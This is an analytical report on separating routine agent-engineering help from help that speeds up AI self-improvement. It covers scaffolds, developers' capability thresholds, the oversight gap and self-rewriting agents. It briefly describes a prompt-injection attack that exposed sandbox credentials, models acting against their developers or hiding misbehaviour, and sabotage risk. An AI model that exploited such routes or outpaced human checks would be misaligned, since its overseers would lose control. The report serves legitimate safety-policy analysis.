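# Drawing the line between ordinary agent engineering and help that dangerously speeds up AI self-improvement

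## Agent engineering and how it could feed AI self-improvement

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Agent engineering is the work of building such programs. Most of it is ordinary software development, and developers routinely ask AI models to help with it. A small part of it could speed up the development of more powerful and more autonomous AI, and anyone who wants to restrict that part first has to identify it.

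### What an agent consists of

One example is an agent that fixes bugs overnight. Debugging is one of the most common jobs that programmers give to AI. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), a survey of more than 30,000 people by Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that 61 percent of those who develop with AI used it for debugging. An engineer at a small accounting software company might start the agent on forty bug reports at six in the evening, go home, and find twenty-five proposed fixes to read in the morning.

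An agent is built around a model, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model cannot open a file or run a test, so it would answer the first bug report with a suggestion and stop.

The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. To fix a bug, for example, the scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of available commands. The model outputs a command, such as one to open the file that computes sales tax, and the scaffold runs it and sends back the file's contents. The model then outputs an edit, and the scaffold applies it, runs the tests and returns the results. The loop repeats until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on time or money. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted service for running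 agents, separates this loop from the sandbox, the environment in which the model runs code and edits files.

Fixing forty bugs produces more text than a model can take in at once. Agents get around this limit with memory, which consists of notes or records that an agent saves in one session and reads in a later one. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, these are files that the model can create, read, update and delete. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, describes a pattern for long coding jobs in which the opening session writes a feature list and a progress file, and each later session begins by reading the progress file. The team behind the pattern kept the feature list in JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. With a progress file, the bug-fixing agent can start a new session and read that bug 17 is done and bug 18 is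 waiting for a missing library.

Orchestration means dividing a task among several agents and combining their results. One agent might sort bug reports, five might write fixes, and another might review them. For coding sessions lasting several hours, Anthropic settled on three agents: a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that judges it.

Developers can do this work outside an AI lab. The software engineer Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. Osmani adds that most of what Google and Anthropic sell is the work of making that pattern recoverable, secure and observable at scale.

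Agents have spread quickly. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which surveyed 1,100 people in April, found that 59 percent used agents at work, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Most ran a single agent, and 16 percent ran several overlapping or coordinated ones. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of over 15,000 professional developers between May and July, respondents estimated that agents wrote about 47 percent of their code unaided. That figure is probably a little high, because respondents picked from broad ranges and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112 percent. Scaling the total back to 100 percent brings the agents' share to about 42 percent. Even so, a rule that treated agents or AI-written code as suspicious in themselves would cover a large part of the software industry.

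### Training code and the model itself

Training code is software that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, whereas the overnight agent leaves its model's weights unchanged. In the basic procedure for a language model, the code feeds the model a passage, measures how badly it predicted each next word, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. The accounting company might run training code for an afternoon to fine-tune a small model on its old bug reports. At a much larger scale, developers use training code for pretraining, which builds a large model from scratch using a vast body of text and thousands of specialised chips.

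Help with training code often means making it run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a standard exercise in which the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Faster code lets a developer train longer, or try more ideas, on the same chips.

The two kinds of work differ in who gains. If the engineer improves the scaffold so that the agent fixes thirty bugs a night instead of twenty-five, the accounting company gains, along with anyone who copies the scaffold. If a developer trains a better model, the agent fixes more bugs as soon as the company switches to it, and other coding agents, customer-service agents and tutoring programs that use the model also improve, without any changes to their scaffolds.

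Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so they added context resets to the harness. When they ran the same harness with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the habit had disappeared and the resets were "dead weight". The fix had helped the products that contained it, but only while they ran on Sonnet 4.5.

Agent engineering can overlap with model development because a scaffold can be a tool for making models. An agent that is good at fixing accounting software is probably also good at fixing training code, and if somebody uses it for that, improving the scaffold also improves the next model.

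### From engineering help to self-improvement

In automated AI R&D, AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It treats automation as a matter of degree. At the low end, a model suggests hypotheses to a human researcher, and at the high end, a team of artificial researchers carries out all four steps.

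Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI in such a way that each improvement speeds up the next. A model that writes some of its successor's code has helped to build it, but the process is recursive only if that help makes the successor faster or better at its share of the next round, and so on. Shortages of computing power, or the difficulty of fitting AI into real organisations, could slow this process. Chan and colleagues consider at least some speed-up plausible but note that the evidence for the stronger scenarios is limited.

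Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an explainer by the Associated Press, some count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others count only fully autonomous work. Anthropic uses a strict definition, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people, and says the industry is not there yet. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the reporters that a milder kind has been going on for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. Both descriptions can be true, which is a reason to ask what a speaker means by the term before reacting to it.

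There is also some suspicion of Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) noted that the company published its warning days after filing confidentially to go public, and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that its call for the option of a slowdown was genuine. These doubts are a reason to want outside measurements as well as the company's internal figures, though they do not make those figures wrong.

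Deciding whether to help with a particular request requires a narrower idea, marginal uplift, which is what the help adds to what the requester could do anyway with other tools. If a developer can build a basic long-running agent in an evening, a model that writes the script saves at most that evening, and less if another assistant would have written it too. A little-known method for keeping ten thousand chips busy during pretraining could save months for a company that owns the chips, but it is almost no use to a student with a laptop, at least until the student passes it on. The sophistication of an answer is therefore a poor guide to its uplift, which depends on who receives it and what else they have.

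### Three routes to harm

Help of this kind could lead to harm in three rather different ways.

One risk is that other developers reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and without matching safeguards. For example, a team might get help with its training code, train a stronger model than it otherwise could have, and release it with weak protection against misuse. Chan and colleagues include capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction among those that faster progress could bring forward. They add that speed is not bad in itself, because the order in which capabilities arrive also matters. If AI that forecasts attacks improves sooner than AI that helps carry them out, acceleration could leave people safer. They worry because safety may be harder to measure than capability, and therefore harder to speed up. If a system hides its misbehaviour, it can be difficult to tell whether safety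 is improving at all. Laws and institutions also take years to respond to a new technology, even when the technology moves quickly. The recipient's resources matter a great deal for this risk, because few organisations have the chips to train a model near the frontier, the highest level of capability that exists.

A user can also turn an existing model into an agent that acts harmfully on its own. The danger depends on which tools and passwords the scaffold gives the agent, how long it lets the agent run, how many copies the agent can start, and whether a person approves its actions. Anthropic found such a weakness in an early design of its own service, where code written by the model ran in the same sandbox as the access credentials. By planting an instruction in text the agent would read, an attacker only had to persuade the model to look around its own environment. With the credentials,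 the attacker could then start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. Anthropic's engineers moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. An agent with the same access and a badly worded goal could do damage even without an attacker.

Help with scaffolds can make agents easier to control as well as more autonomous, because the engineer who knows how to keep an agent running for days often also knows how to confine it. Most developers still confine their agents. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 60 percent blocked agents from making unapproved changes to a system, and 63 percent rarely or never let them run entirely on autopilot.

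The remaining route is inside the developer, where its AI may help build successors faster than people can check them. Chan and colleagues describe the problem as an oversight gap, the amount of oversight that the research process needs minus the amount it gets. Automation can widen this gap because automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour to review, while the remaining human researchers may be fewer and may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. It is more worried that the rare cases in which today's models act against their developers' intentions could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors, until people lose control.

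AI R&D could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. METR, an independent evaluation group, objects in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report misses this possibility. A safeguard that takes effect only at full automation could therefore come after the acceleration has begun.

AI can do some of the checking too. Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. That would have been useful, but most of the bugs would still have got through, and an accidental bug is presumably easier to find than a flaw that a model has reason to hide. Rules about what outside customers may ask also do little about this route, because the developer is using its own model.

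### The same code in both places

The line is hard to draw because the code rarely shows which of these things it is for. Anthropic built its harness so that every environment connects to it through the same interface, which takes a name and an input and returns text. The harness works identically whether the other end is a server, a phone or a game emulator. This generality is good engineering, but it also means that a few settings separate a harmless agent from a worrying one.

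| Component | Customer-service agent | AI research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Resolve the customer's complaint | Lower the error of a model in training |
| Tools | Order database, refund system | Training code, a cluster of chips |
| Memory | What this customer asked last week | Which experiments failed last week |
| Orchestration | One agent drafts a reply, another checks it | Several agents run experiments, another compares them |

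The loop, the functions that save and load notes, and the messages between agents can be the same in both columns. A developer who writes "my agent forgets what it was doing after a restart, please add a progress file" could be working on a project in either column, and the most helpful answer would be the same.

Some of the work in the right-hand column should not be prevented. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied an AI safety question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

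Training code is easier to recognize, but the work people do on it can be ordinary. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tried one environment setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and a person would normally have needed two or three days. The accounting company's agent goes through the same steps every night.

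## Deciding which danger the line should guard against

The same code can run a refund system or a research laboratory, so the line has to be based on the harm it should prevent rather than on the code. Three of the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a safety policy organised around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Each policy has at least one threshold for automated AI R&D, set where the developer thinks AI's part in AI research becomes dangerous.

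### Anthropic's two paths to the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and its current version took effect on July 8. Its threshold for automated R&D covers AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic names energy, robotics and weapons as examples, but for now it assesses only AI research, because that field is easier to assess and because faster AI progress would make the other dangers arrive sooner.

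One way Anthropic's models can cross the threshold is by becoming able to do the work of the company's "entire set" of research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times what those people cost. If those employees cost a billion dollars a year, the AI replacement could cost up to five billion. The test is demanding because of the word "entire". An AI that did the work of nine researchers in ten would not pass, although the company's research would by then look very different.

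The alternative is "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate of progress. To meet this definition, the company must observe or expect capabilities to rise at least twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions to research. It must compare the new rate with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

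Doubling the rate of AI progress means squaring the yearly gain, because gains in AI multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a doubled rate would deliver in one. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold that year, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old pace. Anthropic therefore warns against confusing this measure with a doubling of researchers' productivity. In this report's terms, the threshold concerns progress acceleration, and reaching it would take a larger researcher speed-up.

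Anthropic's earlier thresholds started lower. The company added its first AI R&D threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher level if it dramatically accelerated the rate of scaling. The rewritten policy of February 2026 has a single threshold, so a model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior ones would have crossed AI R&D-4 but might not cross the current threshold.

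The danger behind the threshold has also changed. In May 2025, Anthropic said the scenarios behind AI R&D-4 mostly involved AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside, and generally did not depend on anyone stealing a model. Sabotage now has its own threshold, which applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could reach that threshold long before it automated research. Anthropic concedes that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured R&D thresholds with lighter requirements.

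In the July 2026 revision, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose new ideas become harder to find, which alone would halve the rate of progress, but AI tools restore the old rate. AI would then be doubling progress compared with a world without it, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It intends the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

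The decision makes sense if the worry is runaway progress, but less sense if it is the oversight gap that Chan and colleagues describe. In this example, AI would do much of the research, and people would still have to check its work even though progress looked normal.

Crossing the threshold mainly changes what Anthropic does in-house. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, to fund ambitious security research, and to publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls the roadmap's contents public goals rather than hard commitments. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence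 that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The delay lasts only until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

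OpenAI equates the Critical level with fully automated AI R&D. The early sign is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. A company that cut twenty weeks to ten would double its rate of progress. That would meet Anthropic's threshold if AI were the cause, but fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level.

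OpenAI sets its Critical line later than Anthropic's but attaches a harsher consequence to it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The halt depends on a judgement that the line has been reached, and *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that OpenAI certifies its own models. Outside bodies evaluated GPT-5.5 in the biological and cybersecurity categories, but not in self-improvement. The critique adds that OpenAI never defines the safeguards that would end a halt. Both objections seem right to me as a reading of the framework, though a promise to halt, even a vague one, is still stronger than a public goal.

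*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High level and the smaller Sol model does not. Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has deployed externally. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting this openly but doubts that its extra monitoring would be enough if it mattered most.

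Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets separate levels for speeding up AI development and for replacing the researchers who do it. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google's use of it to develop AI has substantially accelerated progress from historical rates. The framework doesn't put a number on "substantially". A model reaches the automation level when it could take over all the work of any Google research team that tries to make AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost. Anthropic allows up to five times the cost, so its threshold would cover an expensive replacement that Google's would miss.

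Google DeepMind recommends level 3 protection against theft for models that reach its acceleration level and level 4 for those that reach its automation level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It says level 4 would work only if the whole industry adopted it. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases such a model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, judges the new version of the framework an improvement but notes that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

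| Threshold | What it measures | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a substantial cause | Logs of critical development work, security research, risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
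| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3 and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Security level 4 and a safety case |

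METR complains that research could accelerate long before full automation, but this objection applies to some of these levels more than others. Anthropic's doubling and Google DeepMind's acceleration level can take effect while people still do much of the work. OpenAI's High level can too, but reaching it triggers the least.

### What the laws cover

Legislators have given automated AI R&D less attention. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from causes such as help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Automated AI R&D is not one of the listed causes, although it could contribute to several of them. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and also has no separate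 threshold for automated AI R&D.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks, including loss of control, and its description of that risk mentions AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI.

In May, OpenAI (2026) also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code. The framework's risk tiers are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Self-improvement has no tier of its own and is still covered by the voluntary Preparedness Framework. The companies' own wording is therefore the most specific guidance available, and how they interpret it matters a great deal.

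### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

That interpretation came into dispute in early November 2026. Anthropic, preparing to sell shares to the public, wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the company has already met it. The argument rests on an investigation by METR, where Cotra works, but Cotra took no part in the investigation and read only the public version. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing.

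Most of Cotra's case holds up under the July wording. Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and METR's estimate makes that much more than plausible. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it only expects. A company that thinks it may imminently cross the line is close to expecting to cross it, although securities filings routinely use "may" when listing things that might happen.

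Anthropic could still object to METR's baseline. METR compared one year with the year before, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest stretch of at least three model generations before AI contributed much. The required comparison could show less acceleration than METR's figure if an earlier stretch was faster, or more if AI was already helping in METR's comparison year.

The policy also requires a trend that seems likely to produce still greater acceleration, so a single jump to a steady, faster pace might not qualify. Cotra responds that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, while the human workforce grows only at about its old rate, so AI must contribute more and more just to sustain the new pace. This is a good reason to think AI's contribution is growing, but it is weaker evidence that progress will speed up further. The growing contribution might only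 offset the growing difficulty, and Anthropic excluded that situation in July.

On the published evidence, I think Cotra is probably right that the doubling has happened. The condition about further acceleration remains open, and outsiders cannot settle it because the public version of METR's report leaves out most of the evidence that its investigators found most informative. Under the policy, only Anthropic's own conclusion about whether a model has crossed the line counts. If Anthropic concludes that one has, it must obtain an outside review of any risk report on that model whose public version omits important information.

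### From a threshold to a line for requests

Suppose Anthropic agreed with Cotra tomorrow, and an engineer at the accounting company then asked Claude for a progress file so that the bug-fixing agent could pick up where it left off. Anthropic would have to watch its own research more closely, but it would know no more than before about whether Claude should write the file. The threshold describes what a model can do, or how fast a company is moving, and both are the same for every request the model receives that day.

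Companies build filters for dangerous biology from capability thresholds, but those thresholds differ in content from the one for self-improvement. OpenAI's High level for biology applies to a model that, compared with the tools of 2021, gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. That definition includes an actor, a baseline and a route to harm, so a person could use it to sort requests, at least roughly, without having seen a filter. The High level for self-improvement also has a baseline, but the only people in it are OpenAI's own researchers, whose use of the model is the company's ordinary business.

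The required safeguards differ in the same way. At the High level for biology, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before it releases a model, as well as security controls. For self-improvement at the same level, it lists only the security controls. These guard against someone stealing the model's weights and running it without limits, but they do nothing about a paying customer who asks for help with training code.

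There are partial exceptions. Anthropic recommends that, at the automated R&D threshold, any frontier developer should be able to argue that its products do not make any user or team, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's safeguards for its R&D levels include measures against large-scale misuse. Both companies recognise that customers' use matters, but neither identifies the kinds of help that would raise the risk.

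The thresholds still help a developer decide when to restrict help. A model far below them can add little to anyone's AI research, so a strict filter on it would do more harm than good. Help from a model near them could matter, so the developer has reason to look at requests more carefully. Even then, a crossing inside a frontier company is only limited evidence of what outsiders could do with the model. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models integrated with workflows rather than from a model alone. An outside customer will probably gain less because they have the model without Google's workflows, chips or unpublished methods.

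A line for requests needs the same three parts as OpenAI's definition for biology.

Customers' requests matter mainly when the danger is another developer building strong models without matching safeguards, or a user setting up a harmful agent. The check for the first is whether the help speeds up the development of stronger models, and the check for the second is how much the agent can do without a person's approval. A ban on "help with autonomous agents" would stop a great deal of harmless work and still allow help with speeding up a pretraining pipeline. I would aim the line for AI R&D at the risk from other developers, and cover harmful agents mainly through rules against specific harms, such as break-ins and fraud.

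The company policies often compare a model with a past baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 for biology and its researchers' situation in 2024 for self-improvement, and Anthropic mentions the best models of 2023 as a comparison for novel weapons. With a fixed date, a model doesn't count as less dangerous merely because several companies have released equally dangerous ones. But a fixed date is nearly useless for judging a single answer about agents, because almost any competent coding help is a large gain over 2021. Marginal uplift has to be measured against what another assistant would write today, and by that measure the same help may save only a few minutes.

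That comparison has a weakness, since every developer can excuse its help by saying that others offer the same. Anthropic recognises this problem in its decisions about whole models. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report if such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Nobody could do that for each request, but a workable substitute is to count only the alternatives that would remain if other careful developers drew the same line, such as textbooks, published code and models whose weights anyone can download.

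The line could guard against a particular kind of **actor**. In biology, the worrying actor is often a novice, and many novices could gain a lot from expert help. In AI research, by contrast, a student with a laptop can't use advice about ten thousand chips, while a leading laboratory has the chips and already knows most of the answer. Google DeepMind similarly explains that the danger at its automation level comes from actors "with adequate computational resources". Help would therefore matter most to a fairly small group with plenty of chips but too little expertise, such as a newly funded company or a government programme that has bought hardware faster than it can hire engineers.

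Such an actor need not have bad intentions. A person who wants to make a pathogen as a weapon has revealed a harmful purpose, but a company that wants to train a better model is doing something lawful and usually useful. The concern is that the company may release the model with weak safeguards, perhaps without intending or foreseeing it.

One possible line is to withhold help that would let an organisation with enough chips to train a near-frontier model do so months sooner than it could with other available tools, unless there is good reason to expect matching safeguards. The threshold of months is a judgement, and a stricter line could use weeks. Either version clearly permits the accounting company's progress file, because other tools could produce it in an evening and it involves no model training.

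A request for an unpublished way to keep ten thousand chips busy during pretraining is harder to judge. The method could clearly lead to a stronger model and may have no good substitute, so whether to help depends on what chips and safeguards the requester has. The request will rarely include reliable evidence of either, so whoever applies the line will have to estimate both from the kind of help requested and what they know about the account.

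## Judging help with scaffolds, memory and orchestration

A line aimed at organisations with thousands of chips does not cover most requests for help with agents, because a developer can improve a scaffold, the program around a model, on a laptop. Whether that matters depends on how much capability a scaffold adds to the same model. If it adds little, help with scaffolds will rarely come near the line. If it adds as much as a new generation of models, people could get much stronger AI without training anything, and a rule about training would not cover them.

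*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, including its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In the self-improving coding agents the paper studies, θ never changes, and each round replaces Σ with a new version. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh (2026) point out that rules for AI self-improvement often check only whether θ has changed, so the rules can miss such agents entirely. They propose an experiment to test whether this gap matters but do not run it. Other researchers have measured how much an agent can improve when only Σ changes.

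### What a better scaffold does

Suppose the first version of the accounting company's overnight agent can only display or overwrite a whole file. To change one line of the sales-tax code, the model has to output all nine hundred lines again, and it sometimes changes another line by mistake. With a better editing tool, it can look at lines 200 to 240 and replace a single phrase. The model then makes fewer mistakes and has more room in its context to work on the bug, though it is no more capable than before.

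The engineer might then add retries. If each attempt at a hard bug has a 40 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 78 percent (1 − 0.6³). The real gain is smaller, because a model that has misread the tax rule once will probably misread it again. Retries also depend on self-checking, since the scaffold has to pick out the correct attempt. It can run the company's tests on each one or have another copy of the model compare them.

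The engineer can also let the agent run longer, provided it doesn't lose track of its work. Besides saved notes, many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

A few such repairs can raise a score considerably. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model in which a scaffold has L parts, d of them faulty, and a task succeeds only if all k parts it needs are sound. The chance of success is then ((L − d)/L)^k. If 10 of 50 parts are faulty and a task needs five parts, the agent succeeds 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Repairing five of the faulty parts raises that to 59 percent (0.9⁵).

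By the same reasoning, the repair doesn't help with a task that relies on other parts. Running the tests after every edit helps a bug-fixing agent because the tests show clearly whether the code works. A tutoring agent has no such tests, so the same loop doesn't help it.

### Estimates from 2023

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to express gains of this sort in a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They took a model trained with compute C, noted its score with an enhancement, and estimated the training compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised that score as much as using five times the training compute would.

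| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times as much |
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | Unchanged |
| Generating 100 solutions and submitting the one that a checking model rates highest | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times as much |
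| An agent that plans, keeps notes and learns from failed attempts | Over 10 on short programming problems | About 80 times as much |

Most of the enhancements scored above 5. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training run. Davidson and colleagues concluded that many more people could improve a frontier model's abilities this way than could afford to train one.

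They ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Their unit can also mislead, because more training tends to help with nearly everything, while an enhancement often helps in only one domain. For example, training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of over 3,900 on tests of following instructions and none on many other language tests.

The baselines are also outdated. The agent in the table was compared with a model that had only seen a few worked examples in its prompt, whereas a developer today starts from a model that already reasons step by step, uses tools and works in a loop. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much the next scaffold improvement would add. More recent experiments report raw scores instead of compute, but they start from something closer to current practice.

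### One model in two scaffolds

METR (2026) tested whether models perform better in AI companies' own coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, than in METR's plainer scaffolds. It compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half its attempts. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. The other, Triframe, has copies of the model suggest several actions and further copies rate them, then carries out only the highest-rated one. Claude Code and Codex have far more elaborate prompts, and each company has tuned its tool to its own models.

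The more elaborate tools, Claude Code and Codex, did no better than the simpler scaffolds. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, which is about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) barely changed its result.

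METR ran the tools unattended, although people normally check in on them. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once submitted a poor solution because it had reached the end of its plan. The commercial tools may well do better at what their makers designed them for. Still, the result suggests that once an agent has a competent loop, more scaffolding adds little across a broad range of software tasks.

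The results on ARC-AGI-3 look very different. This benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compared two setups for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, then ran a similar comparison on games it keeps private, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figures for the newest model, the first to reach 100 percent.

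| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. In the setup that OpenAI criticised, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The adapted setup kept the reasoning and used compaction when the record grew too long. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly three times as high and produced a sixth of the output.

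With GPT-6 Astra, retention mattered more than how long the model thought. At the low reasoning setting, ARC Prize measured a score of 17.5 percent in the standard setup and 98.0 percent in the adapted one. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports a similar gain for Claude Opus 5, from an official score of 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent with its own harness. That result deserves more caution because the company was testing its own product.

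These gains are enormous, but they are a poor guide to the uplift from engineering help. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and runs its own products that way, so the standard setup removes something the models normally have. ARC Prize removes it for a good reason, which is to compare all developers' models through the same plain interface. An ordinary developer can get the benefit by switching on two documented settings, so a model that explains those settings saves the developer some time reading the documentation.

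METR's comparison is probably closer to the typical request, in which a developer has a working agent and wants a better one. The ARC-AGI-3 figures are more useful as a warning to anyone who assesses a model's abilities before deciding how strictly to restrict it, because an unsuitable scaffold can make a capable model look weak.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

People designed all the scaffolds in METR's test, but researchers have also had the agent do the design. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the researchers used testing instead.

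Their system started with one simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of all working agents so far. It favoured agents that scored well and had few offspring, but even a weak agent had some chance. The parent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed one new feature, and wrote it into a copy of its own code. The system then tested this new agent on a coding benchmark. If the new agent still ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive and could become a parent itself.

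After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The model's weights stayed fixed. The new features were the sort a competent engineer would add, such as viewing a file by line numbers, making several attempts at a task, and using another model to choose among them.

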